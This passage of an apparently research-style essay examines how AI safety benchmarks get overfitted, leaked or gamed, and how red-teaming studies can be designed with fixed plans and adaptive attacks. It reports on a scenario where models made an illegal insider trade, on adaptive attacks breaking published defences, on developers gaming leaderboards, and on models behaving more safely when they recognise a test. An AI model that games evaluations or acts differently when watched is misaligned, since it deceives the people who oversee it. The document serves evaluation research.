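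Claude Sonnet 4 never made the illegal trade. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs with the published wording, but almost never in the much shorter and much longer variants. Llama 3.3 made it in more than 85% of runs with the published wording, but hardly ever in the much shorter variants. Aithos suggests that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 were exposed to the scenario during training, and that this created a blind spot around it.

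Aithos's own results make this doubtful. Several older models, including some trained before the scenario came out, also misbehaved most on the published wording or on variants of similar length. Aithos accepts that the original text may simply be good at provoking the behaviour in these models. The same explanation could hold for the newer models. Qwen 3 also failed about as often on variants of similar length, which it could not have memorised, as on the original. Aithos also describes Llama 3.3 inconsistently, reporting near-perfect refusal of much longer variants in one passage and high, erratic failure rates for longer variants in another.

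Selection may also contribute. Researchers tend to publish a scenario because it produced striking behaviour, so its paraphrases should on average produce less of that behaviour, just as the best-scoring of twelve attack settings should do worse on a second run. With a single scenario, researchers can't distinguish this from an effect of training.

The experiment does show that a single prompt can establish little about a model. Testers would conclude that Llama 3.3 is nearly always willing to trade on inside information if they used only the published wording, and almost never willing if they used only the short variants.

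### New requests from old templates

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared more closely matched prompts. To test safety in 60 languages, they took 200 HarmBench requests, replaced the dangerous terms in each with blanks to make a template, and filled the blanks with other terms of the same type. They also wrote two paraphrases of each template, and did the same with 500 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset.

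The study reports that paraphrasing did not raise the ASR on HarmBench. For six of seven models, the paraphrases had a slightly lower ASR than the main templates. This is not clear evidence against overfitting, because the comparison did not include the published wording. Both sets of prompts were refilled templates, nearly all of them translated.

The paper's separate results for English provide a better comparison. They include the original requests and the refilled English versions, and the same judge scored both.

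| Model | HarmBench, published | HarmBench, refilled | WildGuardMix, published | WildGuardMix, refilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 11.9% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
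| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

On HarmBench, no model did noticeably worse on the new requests, and several did better. If these models had learned to refuse the exact wording of the published requests, their attack success rate (ASR) should have been higher on the new ones. With only 200 published requests, the comparison could have missed a modest increase, but it would have detected a gap as large as the one Young reported.

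On WildGuardMix, the ASR rose for seven of the eight models, from an average of 2.4% to 3.9%. Contamination is more likely here, since the prompts come from the part of the dataset meant for training. But WildGuardMix prompts are long and elaborate, and rewording them changes how they frame the request. The paraphrases of these prompts had a higher ASR than the main templates for all seven models in that comparison, although both were new. Rewording therefore seems to raise the ASR even without contamination, which could account for much of the increase.

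These results don't test for overfitting to a style, because the refilled HarmBench requests are as blunt as the originals. They also depend on automated judges, both to select refilled requests good enough to keep and to classify responses as harmful.

Another of the paper's figures could easily be mistaken for proof of overfitting. Olmo-3.1-32B refused all 200 original HarmBench requests, but at least one refilled version of each succeeded. Each request had about 870 refilled versions across the 60 languages, so this is another rate that counts a request as a success if any of many attempts works.

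If developers were gradually fitting their models to HarmBench, their scores on it should also improve with each generation. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports attack success rates of 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6% for Google's first four Gemma generations on HarmBench's text requests. The first Gemma came out in the same month as the benchmark, so Google had hardly any time to tune it on the published requests. When the researchers evolved new attacks against each model, the third generation again refused least often and the fourth most often. These results are only weak evidence against overfitting, because the figures for the original requests come from one run per model and many other things changed between generations.

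### A design that could tell the causes apart

None of these safety studies tests models from both before and after the benchmark's publication on new requests of the same kind as the originals. A study that did could separate the three causes, because a model finished before the benchmark appeared cannot have been fitted to it. Any gap between that model's results on old and new requests must come from the requests themselves or from chance.

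| Cause | Models from before publication | Models from after publication |
|---|---|---|
| New requests harder or different | A gap | A similar gap |
| Adaptive overfitting | No gap | A gap, even if the training data contains no test items |
| Contamination | No gap | A gap, mainly on items that the training data contains |

The researchers would write the new requests using the same method as the original benchmark. For HarmBench, this means the same categories in the same proportions, similar length, and the same blunt style. They would have to remove near-copies from both the old and new sets. If the benchmark includes harmless requests, the new set needs the same share of them, or the difference will distort the comparison, as it did in Young's study.

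Following the original recipe may not be enough to match the old benchmark's difficulty. Recht and colleagues had detailed documentation, but their new images were still harder, and they called it "astonishingly hard" to reproduce the original test sets. The researchers could therefore write more requests than they need, try them on the older models, and choose a set on which those models have the same ASR as on the old benchmark. They should then check the match on other older models, because it may be partly luck on the models used to choose the requests.

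The same judge should grade both sets, with human labels to check its error rates on each. Some judges, like the HarmBench classifier, were built by the benchmark's own developers and may grade familiar requests more accurately than new ones. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) shows how to separate the effects of requests and judges by testing every combination of prompts and scoring methods from five safety benchmarks. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but the ranks of fine-tuned models (those trained further for a particular purpose) changed considerably.

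Researchers can correct for a difference in difficulty between the old and new requests by subtracting the older models' gap in attack success rate (ASR) from the newer models' gap. Suppose the older models have an ASR of 20% on the old requests and 24% on the new ones, while the newer models have 5% and 15%. The older models could not have been fitted to the benchmark, so their four-point gap measures how much harder the new requests are. Subtracting it from the newer models' ten-point gap leaves six points for overfitting and contamination together.

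This subtraction assumes that the new requests would have been harder by the same amount for both groups, which is less plausible when their ASRs are far apart. If the older models went from 40% to 48% and the newer ones from 5% to 10%, the newer models' ASR would have risen by fewer percentage points (five against eight), but it would have doubled while the older models' rose by a fifth. One team could report no sign of overfitting and another clear signs of it from the same data. The study's plan should therefore specify the scale, such as percentage points or ratios, before anyone sees the results. It would also help to include older and newer models with similar ASRs on the old requests, since the choice of scale matters less for them.

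Chance is also an obstacle because the public benchmarks are so small. With 200 old and 200 new requests and an ASR near 10% on both, the margin of error for one model's gap is about six percentage points either way. The margin for the difference between two models' gaps is about eight points if their results are independent. Such a study could easily detect a gap like Qwen3Guard's, but it could miss the six points in the example above. Testing more models helps only to a point, because they all answer the same requests.

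Older models also become unavailable. Golchin and Wetter had to replace Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4 in one of their experiments because Anthropic had withdrawn the older model. Openly available models do not have this problem, since anyone can keep a copy.

A few open models would also help to separate adaptive overfitting from contamination. The developers of Olmo and Apertus publish their training data, so researchers could search it for each benchmark request and its close copies. If the models did better only on requests that appear in the data, contamination would be the likely cause. If they did equally well on benchmark requests that are absent from the data, but worse on matched new requests, the developers' repeated use of the benchmark would be the better explanation.

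Benchmark developers can avoid the matching problem by dividing their requests at random before publication and keeping one part secret, as Kaggle does. If a benchmark is already entirely public, researchers have to write new requests that match the published ones.

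## Does keeping test questions secret prevent overfitting?

Keeping test questions secret prevents some overfitting. A developer cannot train a model on prompts it has never had, so secrecy guards against contamination until the prompts leak. But a developer can still overfit to prompts it hasn't seen by submitting many versions of a system for scoring, because each score reveals a little about the hidden prompts.

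### How returned scores wear out a test

Suppose an organiser holds 400 secret prompts, half of them harmful, and tells developers what percentage a filter classifies correctly. One developer submits 100 useless filters. Each relies on a different irrelevant feature, such as whether the prompt has an even number of letters, so in the long run each would be right half the time. On 400 prompts, their scores will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and the best of the 100 will score about 56% on average.

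The developer can get a higher score by using all the filters' results. She reverses every filter that scored below 50%, so that it blocks what it used to allow, and then has all 100 filters vote on each prompt. Nearly every filter is now right slightly more than half the time on these 400 prompts, and the vote combines these advantages. The combined filter will score about 66% on the secret prompts, although it is no better than a coin toss on other prompts. With 400 useless filters, the best single one would score about 57% and the vote about 79%.

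The two strategies illustrate a general result about a test with n items and a developer who asks k questions, each a request for one score. If the developer fixes all the questions in advance, the largest error among the scores grows roughly as

√(log k / n).

If each question may depend on earlier answers, and the organiser returns exact scores, the worst case grows as

√(k / n).

For 400 items and 100 questions, the first formula gives √(4.6 / 400), or about 11 percentage points, and the second gives √(100 / 400), or 50 points. Both leave out constant factors, which is why the useless filters gained only 6 and 16 points. The formulas are more useful for showing the effect of asking more questions. With 10,000 questions, the first figure rises to only 15 points, while the second exceeds 100 points and so provides no guarantee.

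Developers rarely get close to the worst case. They change a filter because they expect the new version to work better, and successive versions usually agree on most prompts. If two equally good versions disagree on only 5% of the 400 prompts, their scores will typically differ by about one point by chance, compared with 3.5 points for two of the coin-tossing filters. This may help explain why Roelofs and colleagues found so little overfitting on Kaggle, although most of its test sets were also much larger than 400 items.

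### Two ways to reveal less

An organiser can slow the wear by giving less informative answers. Dwork and colleagues proposed one method, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The organiser needs a practice set that developers can see and a secret set, the holdout, which are both random samples from the same population. Each time a developer asks for a score, the algorithm, called Thresholdout, goes through these steps:

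1. Compute the system's score on the practice set and on the holdout.
2. Compare the gap between the two scores with a threshold, such as ten points, after adding a little random noise to the comparison.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, return the practice score.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, return the holdout score with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

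Suppose the developer with the 100 useless filters gets her scores from this algorithm, and the practice set also has 400 prompts. A useless filter's practice and holdout scores will typically differ by about 3.5 points, so the algorithm will almost always return the practice score. If she uses these scores to decide which filters to reverse and then combines the filters by vote, the combination will score about 66% on the practice set but only 50% on the holdout. That gap exceeds the threshold, so the algorithm returns a figure near 50%, and she learns that the improvement wasn't real.

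The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here it hides the influence of any one prompt. The guarantee holds no matter how the developer chooses her questions. The number of prompts needed depends mainly on the budget, and only large gaps use up this budget. The number of prompts also grows with the total number of questions, but only logarithmically. However, a developer who has overfitted to the practice set by less than the threshold may never find out.

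Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for competitions, where the organiser mainly needs an accurate record of each team's best result. For every new entry, the organiser does the following:

1. Score the entry on the secret set.
2. If it beats the team's best announced score by more than a fixed step, such as five points, announce the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
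3. Otherwise, announce the old best score again.

With this method, the developer's first useless filter will probably get an announced score of 50%. Only two or three of the other 99 are likely to score above 55%, and once one of them raises the announced score, another would have to score above 60% to raise it again. She sees the same number for nearly all her filters, so she can't tell which ones to reverse. However many entries she submits, the announced score can rise at most 20 times between 0% and 100%, because each rise must be at least five points.

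The Ladder's error grows at most as the cube root of log(kn) / n. For 400 items, that is about 30 points with 100 entries and 34 with 10,000, again leaving out constant factors. These bounds are too loose to give much assurance about a 400-item test, but they barely increase as entries accumulate. However, the organiser no longer reports accurate scores for individual entries, and a team that makes a real two-point improvement sees no change in its score. Blum and Hardt report that the method worked well on submissions from a real Kaggle competition.

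A participant can get around the Ladder by opening several accounts, since each has its own record. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed to keep the error within ε grows roughly as M / ε³, where M is the number of accounts. If a participant opens ten accounts, the test therefore needs about ten times as many items to keep scores as reliable as with one account.

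### Testing many versions and publishing one

On Chatbot Arena, visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues audited the site's data and found that companies could test several private versions of a model at once without having to publish the results. Meta had tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for image understanding. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues cite the 27 versions as a case of "benchmark hacking" in which the company published only the top scorer.

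The Arena has no fixed list of questions to memorise, because visitors keep writing new ones. Selection can still inflate a score, as it did for the luckiest of the twelve attack settings. If 27 versions are equally good and each gets a separate set of votes, the top scorer will appear about two standard errors better than it is.

Some of Meta's versions were presumably better than others, so the winner's lead may not have been all luck. Singh and colleagues also note that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached the top of the leaderboard on 4 March 2025. Their simulations show that parallel private testing could produce such rapid changes, but so could ordinary competition between companies releasing models at about the same time. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, although the count of private versions does not depend on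 anyone's opinion of the models.

The Arena could remove the part of the lead that is due to luck by collecting fresh votes for the chosen version, or it could at least publish the scores of all the versions.

### How AILuminate divides its prompts

AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, has much larger hidden and practice sets than HarmBench or JailbreakBench. MLCommons, a non-profit association whose members include AI companies and universities, produces it. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *AILuminate*. Three suppliers wrote most of the prompts, and MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool, one for practice and a hidden one for official grading. Each set has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories of harm. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can add to the official set later.

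Developers can use the benchmark in four ways, which MLCommons' *Technical Users* page sets out.

| Test | Prompts | Access to prompts | Judge | Results publishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Public | Openly available model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | On request | Openly available model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | On request | AILuminate's secret judge | No |
| Official | 12,000 | Secret | AILuminate's secret judge | Yes |

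The judge is secret for a different reason from the prompts. A developer who had a copy could build it into a chatbot as a filter and block every response that the judge would mark as harmful. The chatbot would then get a perfect score, even if it still gave harmful responses that the judge missed.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid companies to publish practice results, so a company can't advertise the luckiest of many practice runs. MLCommons produces the official results itself, but its rules permit companies to publish them without requiring it, which leaves some room for selection. MLCommons also doesn't let developers run the official test whenever they like. But in a questionnaire attached to their paper, Ghosh and colleagues answered "no" when asked whether the benchmark allowed developers only a very limited number of evaluations.

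A random division like this one lets researchers measure overfitting directly, as Roelofs and colleagues did with Kaggle's public and private scores. MLCommons says the online practice test very closely approximates the official one, but gives no figures for the difference. Ghosh and colleagues left all test results out of their paper because MLCommons updates them online. If a model responded harmfully to about 5% of the prompts, chance would usually produce a difference of no more than half a percentage point between two sets of 12,000, so even a one-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance. The comparison should use the online practice test, because the offline one uses a different judge.

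Even a gap of zero would not rule out overfitting. Suppliers could write several variants of one prompt, as long as they were not essentially the same. A random draw will put some variants in the practice set and others in the official set. A developer who trains on the practice prompts could then improve the official score without making the model safer in general. To prevent this, MLCommons could have kept all variants of a prompt in the same set.

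Keeping prompts secret also doesn't hide the categories of harm, which MLCommons publishes. A company could make its model refuse anything related to those topics and score well on prompts it has never seen. MLCommons discourages this and may exclude a company that does it. It can also permanently ban a system for breaches of its rules, whether accidental or deliberate.

### When the test items are public

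HarmBench bans tuning on its 410 public test behaviours but has no such way to enforce the ban. Even if every team complies and looks at its test results only once, researchers publish their scores on the same behaviours, and later teams build on the methods that scored best. The field as a whole therefore uses the test set many times, and the later uses depend on earlier results.

Red-teaming competitions can avoid some overfitting by withholding the final tasks until entrants have developed their methods. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, for example, entrants developed automated attacks on one set of harmful behaviours and then faced a new set in the final phase. This tests whether an attack method works on behaviours other than those used to develop it. Organisers can use each set of tasks this way only once, because entrants will then have seen it.

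Benchmark developers can also put a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of a public benchmark. AI companies can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on one of the files, or on a page that quotes the string.

Canary strings don't keep test questions out of training data if a company chooses not to look for them, and they are often lost when someone copies the prompts into a paper, a translation or another dataset. A model that can't complete the string may therefore still have trained on the questions. Completing it shows that the model was exposed to the test, but not how much the exposure changed its score.

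Canaries are even less useful for a secret test of a hosted model. The company receives individual prompts rather than the file containing the string, so searching its logs for the canary would find nothing. If the tester added the string to every prompt, the model could use it to detect the test. MLCommons does not seem to have adopted canaries for the first version of AILuminate.

### Secret prompts and hosted models

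Testers can keep their prompts private when a model is openly available, because they can download it and run it on their own computers. But most of the strongest models run only on their owners' servers, so testers have to send every prompt there. Truong, Wang and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the American college admission test, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* The SAT also relies on secret questions. Students forget most of what they read, but a company can store every prompt exactly and may later train on it by accident.

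AILuminate's official test has this weakness because it sends prompts one at a time to the company's system. Thousands of harmful requests would normally trigger the company's abuse defences, so MLCommons (2026) arranges permission in advance, which also tells the company that a test is coming. Companies have usually promised, often by contract, not to keep the prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that such promises have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. Outsiders cannot easily check whether companies keep these promises.

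The alternative was for the company to hand over the model's weights, which few companies will do. In August 2026, Google announced a test that required neither side to give up its secret. It used a secure enclave, a computing environment in which the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. As Trask and colleagues describe the method, it works as follows:

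1. One side starts the enclave, and the chip signs a digital fingerprint of all the software running inside it.
2. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed to.
3. The company sends in the model and the tester sends in the prompts, each through an encrypted connection.
4. Both sides approve the code for the test. Either may black out parts of its own code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved operations, which cannot send data out.
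5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

In a pilot, Google and its partners tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on reserve prompts from AILuminate that no model had processed before. The non-profit evaluator AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. Trask and colleagues do not report the model's scores in either test, so the pilot is evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety.

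The method still requires some trust. Its privacy guarantee assumes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't collude against the user. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that checked the chip's signature. The partners also couldn't inspect all of Google's code for running the model, because rewriting it with open components would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits. The arrangement probably made an accidental leak much less likely, but it gave weaker protection against a deliberate attempt by Google to see the questions than the full method would.

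Enclaves also don't prevent overfitting to returned scores. If a company could submit 100 filters to an enclave and learn each one's score, it could combine them by voting as before.

### Trusting whoever holds the test

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faults in a test. Golchin and Wetter were able to show that AdvBench was full of near-copies only because they could read it. With a secret benchmark, readers have to trust that the holder removed such copies and excluded requests that many people would consider harmless.

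Truong and colleagues add that the holder may have a conflict of interest, for example if it sells access to the test or advises the companies it grades. They propose keeping the prompts and answers secret but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. The publisher of the SAT, for instance, keeps its questions secret but releases studies of how well scores predict university grades.

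MLCommons follows this approach in part. It publishes its definitions of harm, its grading rules and a sample of prompts, and its board includes people from universities and from large and small companies. But employees of Google, Meta and other AI companies helped develop the benchmark, and sponsoring companies could choose to have their systems included in the first round of results. According to Trask and colleagues, the working groups that wrote the definitions generally couldn't see the prompts. That separation is important, but outsiders can't verify it from a score.

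*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BenchRisk, an attempt to rate such safeguards. It scores 26 benchmarks on several qualities, including longevity, meaning how well a benchmark is protected from losing its value over time. AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity and a private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI scored 52, while no other benchmark scored above 28. These scores reflect expert judgement about each benchmark's precautions, not measured overfitting, and some of the raters had helped create AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues also looked at how quickly models had improved on seven of the benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private ARC-AGI test, but they consider seven benchmarks far too few to draw conclusions.

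### Replacing old prompts

Secret prompts lose value even if nobody leaks them or overfits to them. Once nearly every model refuses a request, that request no longer helps distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. MLCommons therefore plans to replace prompts when results show that they no longer distinguish between models or mostly duplicate other prompts. It will draw on item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to estimate each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones.

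MLCommons could also use reserve prompts to check whether models have overfit to the official set, by testing older and newer models on both. But it can use them as unseen prompts only once, unless it runs them in an enclave or on a model it has downloaded.

Replacing prompts creates another forking path, because the test's holder decides which prompts to drop after seeing how models did on them. If MLCommons dropped mainly the prompts that every model refuses, the remaining test would be harder and attack success rates would rise even though no model had changed. If it dropped prompts that a sponsor's model did badly on, the sponsor's score would improve. MLCommons says it will document its criteria and keep a record of every prompt, and it permits comparisons only between results from the same version of the benchmark. Outsiders could check more if it fixed the rule for dropping prompts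 before each round of results.

### Recognising a test

A model may behave more safely in a test than in ordinary use because it recognises the test, even if it has never seen any of the prompts. Blunt requests for harmful help look like a safety test, and a model can learn this style from the 1,200 prompts that MLCommons publishes or from other public benchmarks. Comparing practice and official scores wouldn't detect this, because both sets of prompts look equally artificial. An enclave wouldn't detect it either, because the model still receives the prompts even though the company can't see them.

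Prompts that resemble real requests would be harder to recognise as tests. MLCommons asked fifteen volunteers to check samples for realism, and the suppliers' prompts generally passed. But all the prompts are invented, because recording real users' harmful requests would have violated their privacy.

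## Can a test be fixed in advance when attackers must adapt?

Researchers can fix most of a test in advance, including what attackers know, how long they have and what counts as success. But they can't fix the attacks themselves if they want to show that a defence holds, and the strongest objection to preregistration in red-teaming is based on this limit.

### The objection

A defence is secure only if it withstands attackers who know how it works and choose each step after seeing the result of the last. A team that registers its attacks in advance tests the defence against a weaker opponent than a real one, and so overstates how secure the defence is. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) adds that for any given attack, someone can build an insecure defence that stops it. If the list of attacks were public, developers could also prepare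 for those attacks in particular.

The requirement that a defence withstand attackers who know how it works comes from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply it to machine learning. They make an exception for small secrets, such as an encryption key, that the defender can easily replace and an attacker can't work out by querying the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that attackers should at least be able to query the model and know its architecture and training algorithm.

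But some claims are more modest. A company might say only that its filter blocks most of the jailbreak prompts already circulating online, and a fixed list of those prompts would test that claim fairly.

An automated attacker can adapt by a fixed rule. PAIR, for example, rewrites its prompt after each reply, but a team can register the program and its settings without knowing which prompts it will write. In Gelman and Loken's notation, the choices φ(y) still depend on the data, but the team has written down the function φ beforehand. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker designed to work against any target model. A team could freeze that attacker and name it in its plan.

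A frozen program is only one attacker and may miss many weaknesses. In *AutoPI* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but withstood an attacker restricted to one family of techniques in only 36%, so the general search had missed weaknesses that a narrower one could find. Developers can also train a defence against a named program, which is one of the intended uses of *GPT-Red*.

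The objection therefore applies fully to plans that list the attacks, partly to plans that name one program, and not at all to plans that fix only the conditions of the test. How much freedom the attacker needs depends on what the team wants to claim.

### Existence, rate and robustness

A team needs only one verified example to show that a weakness exists. How the team found the example doesn't affect whether the failure is real, even if it tried ten million prompts or changed its method every hour. Forking paths and the lack of a plan therefore don't undermine this kind of claim.

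Searching freely is often the only practical way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while someone looking for it might find it quickly.

A successful attack still needs checking, because an attacker who searches for responses that an automated judge marks as harmful will also find the judge's mistakes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. The attack must also stay within the defence's threat model. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack outside it can be important research but doesn't refute what the developers claimed.

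To claim that an attack works at a certain rate, a team needs to fix its measure in advance, including the list of requests and the counting rule. The team can still develop its attack freely if it then freezes the attack and measures it on new requests.

Claiming that a defence holds means claiming that no attack within the threat model succeeds, which Carlini and colleagues call a negative goal. If an attack fixed in advance fails on all 300 randomly chosen requests, the team can be 95% confident that this attack succeeds on less than about 1% of such requests, but it has learned little about other attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How much that failure means depends on how hard capable people tried to break the defence, so the team needs to fix the threat model in advance but let attackers adapt their methods within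 it.

### Defences that passed their authors' tests

The history of machine learning defences supports the objection. Early work focused on adversarial examples, which are inputs (often slightly altered images) that cause a classifier to make a mistake. Almost no developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined, nearly all of which had passed their developers' own adaptive tests.

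A "circumvented" defence could still be of some use. The team had expected one of the thirteen to resist, and in one version of it, accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%. The team chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so they weren't a random sample, but it did report on every defence it had initially selected. Otherwise, a team could attack thirty defences and publish only the thirteen it broke. The developers of twelve of the defences confirmed the results.

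Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in defences for language models. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve recent defences they tested, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

These results strongly refute the original robustness claims, but the 90% figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary attacker would achieve. The team chose whichever method seemed most likely to work against each defence and assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power. It also used different benchmarks for different defences, and warns against comparing scores between defences.

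Someone promoting an attack is tempted to keep trying until it works, while someone promoting a defence is tempted to stop as soon as a few attacks have failed. Tramèr and colleagues found that defence developers often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Preregistering that attack would not have helped, but committing to a minimum amount of serious effort might have, particularly if the developers had let someone else do the attacking.

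### What a plan can fix

A team can specify the contest between attacker and defender in detail without specifying any of the attacker's moves.

| Item | Fixed before the test | Left to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What attackers are told about the defence, and which outputs they see | How to use this knowledge |
| Budget | Queries, computing power, money and minimum working hours | How to divide the budget among ideas |
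| Time | Opening and closing dates | The order of work |
| Stopping rule | Whether the test ends at the first verified break or when the budget runs out | When to abandon a line of attack |
| Success criterion | The definition of a break, the judges and the appeals procedure | Any input that meets the definition and respects the threat model |
| Attackers | Who they are, how they are paid and their ties to the developer | Their tools and methods |
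| Reporting | A promise to report every defence tested, broken or not | Additional findings, labelled exploratory |

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest for programs that distinguish pictures of birds from pictures of bicycles. Attackers would receive the complete code and model, and could submit any picture. They would break a defence if every human judge agreed on what the picture showed and the model confidently gave the other answer. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money. A defence that refused to answer too many ordinary pictures couldn't enter, so none could win by refusing everything.

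A team can also divide a test into stages, with a written rule for moving from one to the next. For example:

1. The team runs known attacks against the defence. If any of them succeeds on more than 5% of requests, the defence fails and the test ends.
2. Otherwise, outside attackers receive full details of the defence and have 60 days to break it. One verified break refutes the claim that it holds.
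3. If there is a break, the team freezes the successful attack and measures its success rate once, on requests that nobody has used before.

Known attacks can rule out bad defences with little effort, but Tramèr and colleagues consider passing them only a sanity check. The second stage tests robustness, and the third measures a rate. If the developer repairs the defence during the second stage, the repaired version is a new defence, and its 60 days should start again.

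### How clinical trials handle repeated looks

Medical researchers have long combined fixed plans with decisions made during a trial. If one treatment is clearly better, it is unethical to keep giving patients the other, so investigators look at the results before a trial ends. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) reported a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 of which had done such interim analyses. Of the 38 investigators who said whether they had a stopping rule, 22 had none.

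Each look at the results is another chance to find a "significant" difference by luck. Suppose a developer compares two equally good filters, using a frozen attack and 500 prompts per filter. She checks the results after every 100 prompts and stops as soon as the p-value is below 0.05. By Pocock's figures, her chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist is about 14%, not 5%. With ten looks it would be 19%, and with unlimited looks she would be certain to find one eventually. Albers (2019), in *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing*, notes that researchers still commonly collect data this way.

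She can bring the overall risk back to 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.0158 at each of the five looks. This threshold is less strict than 0.01, or 5% divided by five, because successive looks share much of the same data. Pocock applied the rule to a real comparison of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was below 0.05 but above 0.0158, so Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

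The rule requires the developer to decide in advance how many times she will look. An error-spending function is more flexible. It treats the 5% as a budget and determines how much of it she may have used by each point in the study. Under a simple version, the amount spent by time t is

α(t) = 0.05 × t,

where t is the share of the planned data collected so far. After 100 of the 500 prompts, she may spend 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so she stops only if the p-value is below 0.01. After 200 she may have spent 0.02 in total. The second threshold works out at about 0.013, because some of the false alarms at the second look would already have ended the test at the first. If she looks after 130 prompts instead of 100, the formula gives a new allowance, so the timing can change as long as she doesn't choose it by looking at the results.

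Other rules save most of the budget for the end, because early results are unstable. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes one, the O'Brien-Fleming rule, that is very strict at first but still allows a threshold of about 0.04 at the last of five looks. The paper also describes a Brazilian stroke trial that used error spending. The plan allowed the investigators to stop a quarter of the way through if the p-value was below 0.0125. It was 0.004, and they stopped after following 174 of the planned 690 patients.

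In clinical trials, an independent board usually reviews interim results, and Pocock advised keeping them partly secret from the investigators. A red-teaming study could do the same, so that neither the attackers' employer nor the defence's developer decides when to stop.

Futility rules, which are common in medical trials, would be dangerous in red-teaming. Investigators often stop a trial when it is unlikely to show a benefit if it continues. This doesn't increase the risk of approving a useless treatment, because the treatment remains unproven. But if a red team stops attacking a defence because success looks unlikely, the defence passes. A futility rule would therefore make the plan require the same early stopping that made so many defences look strong.

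### When the attacker chooses what to test next

Error spending works when the same comparison continues between looks, but in a free search the attacker also changes what is being tested. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a betting-based method for such searches. As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains the idea, a gambler bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

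Suppose a developer claims that a system responds safely at least 90% of the time in every sizeable group of requests. An auditor suspects that some group does worse and bets as if the safe-response rate there were 70%. She starts with $1, picks any group she likes and draws a request from it at random. An unsafe response multiplies her money by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. A safe one multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. If the true rate is exactly 90%, her expected multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7 / 0.9) = 1, so the bet is fair.

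She may switch groups after every response and stop whenever she likes. If the developer's claim is true, her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so she can reject the claim at the 5% level if she reaches it. Four unsafe responses among nine would be enough, since 3⁴ × 0.78⁵ is about 23.

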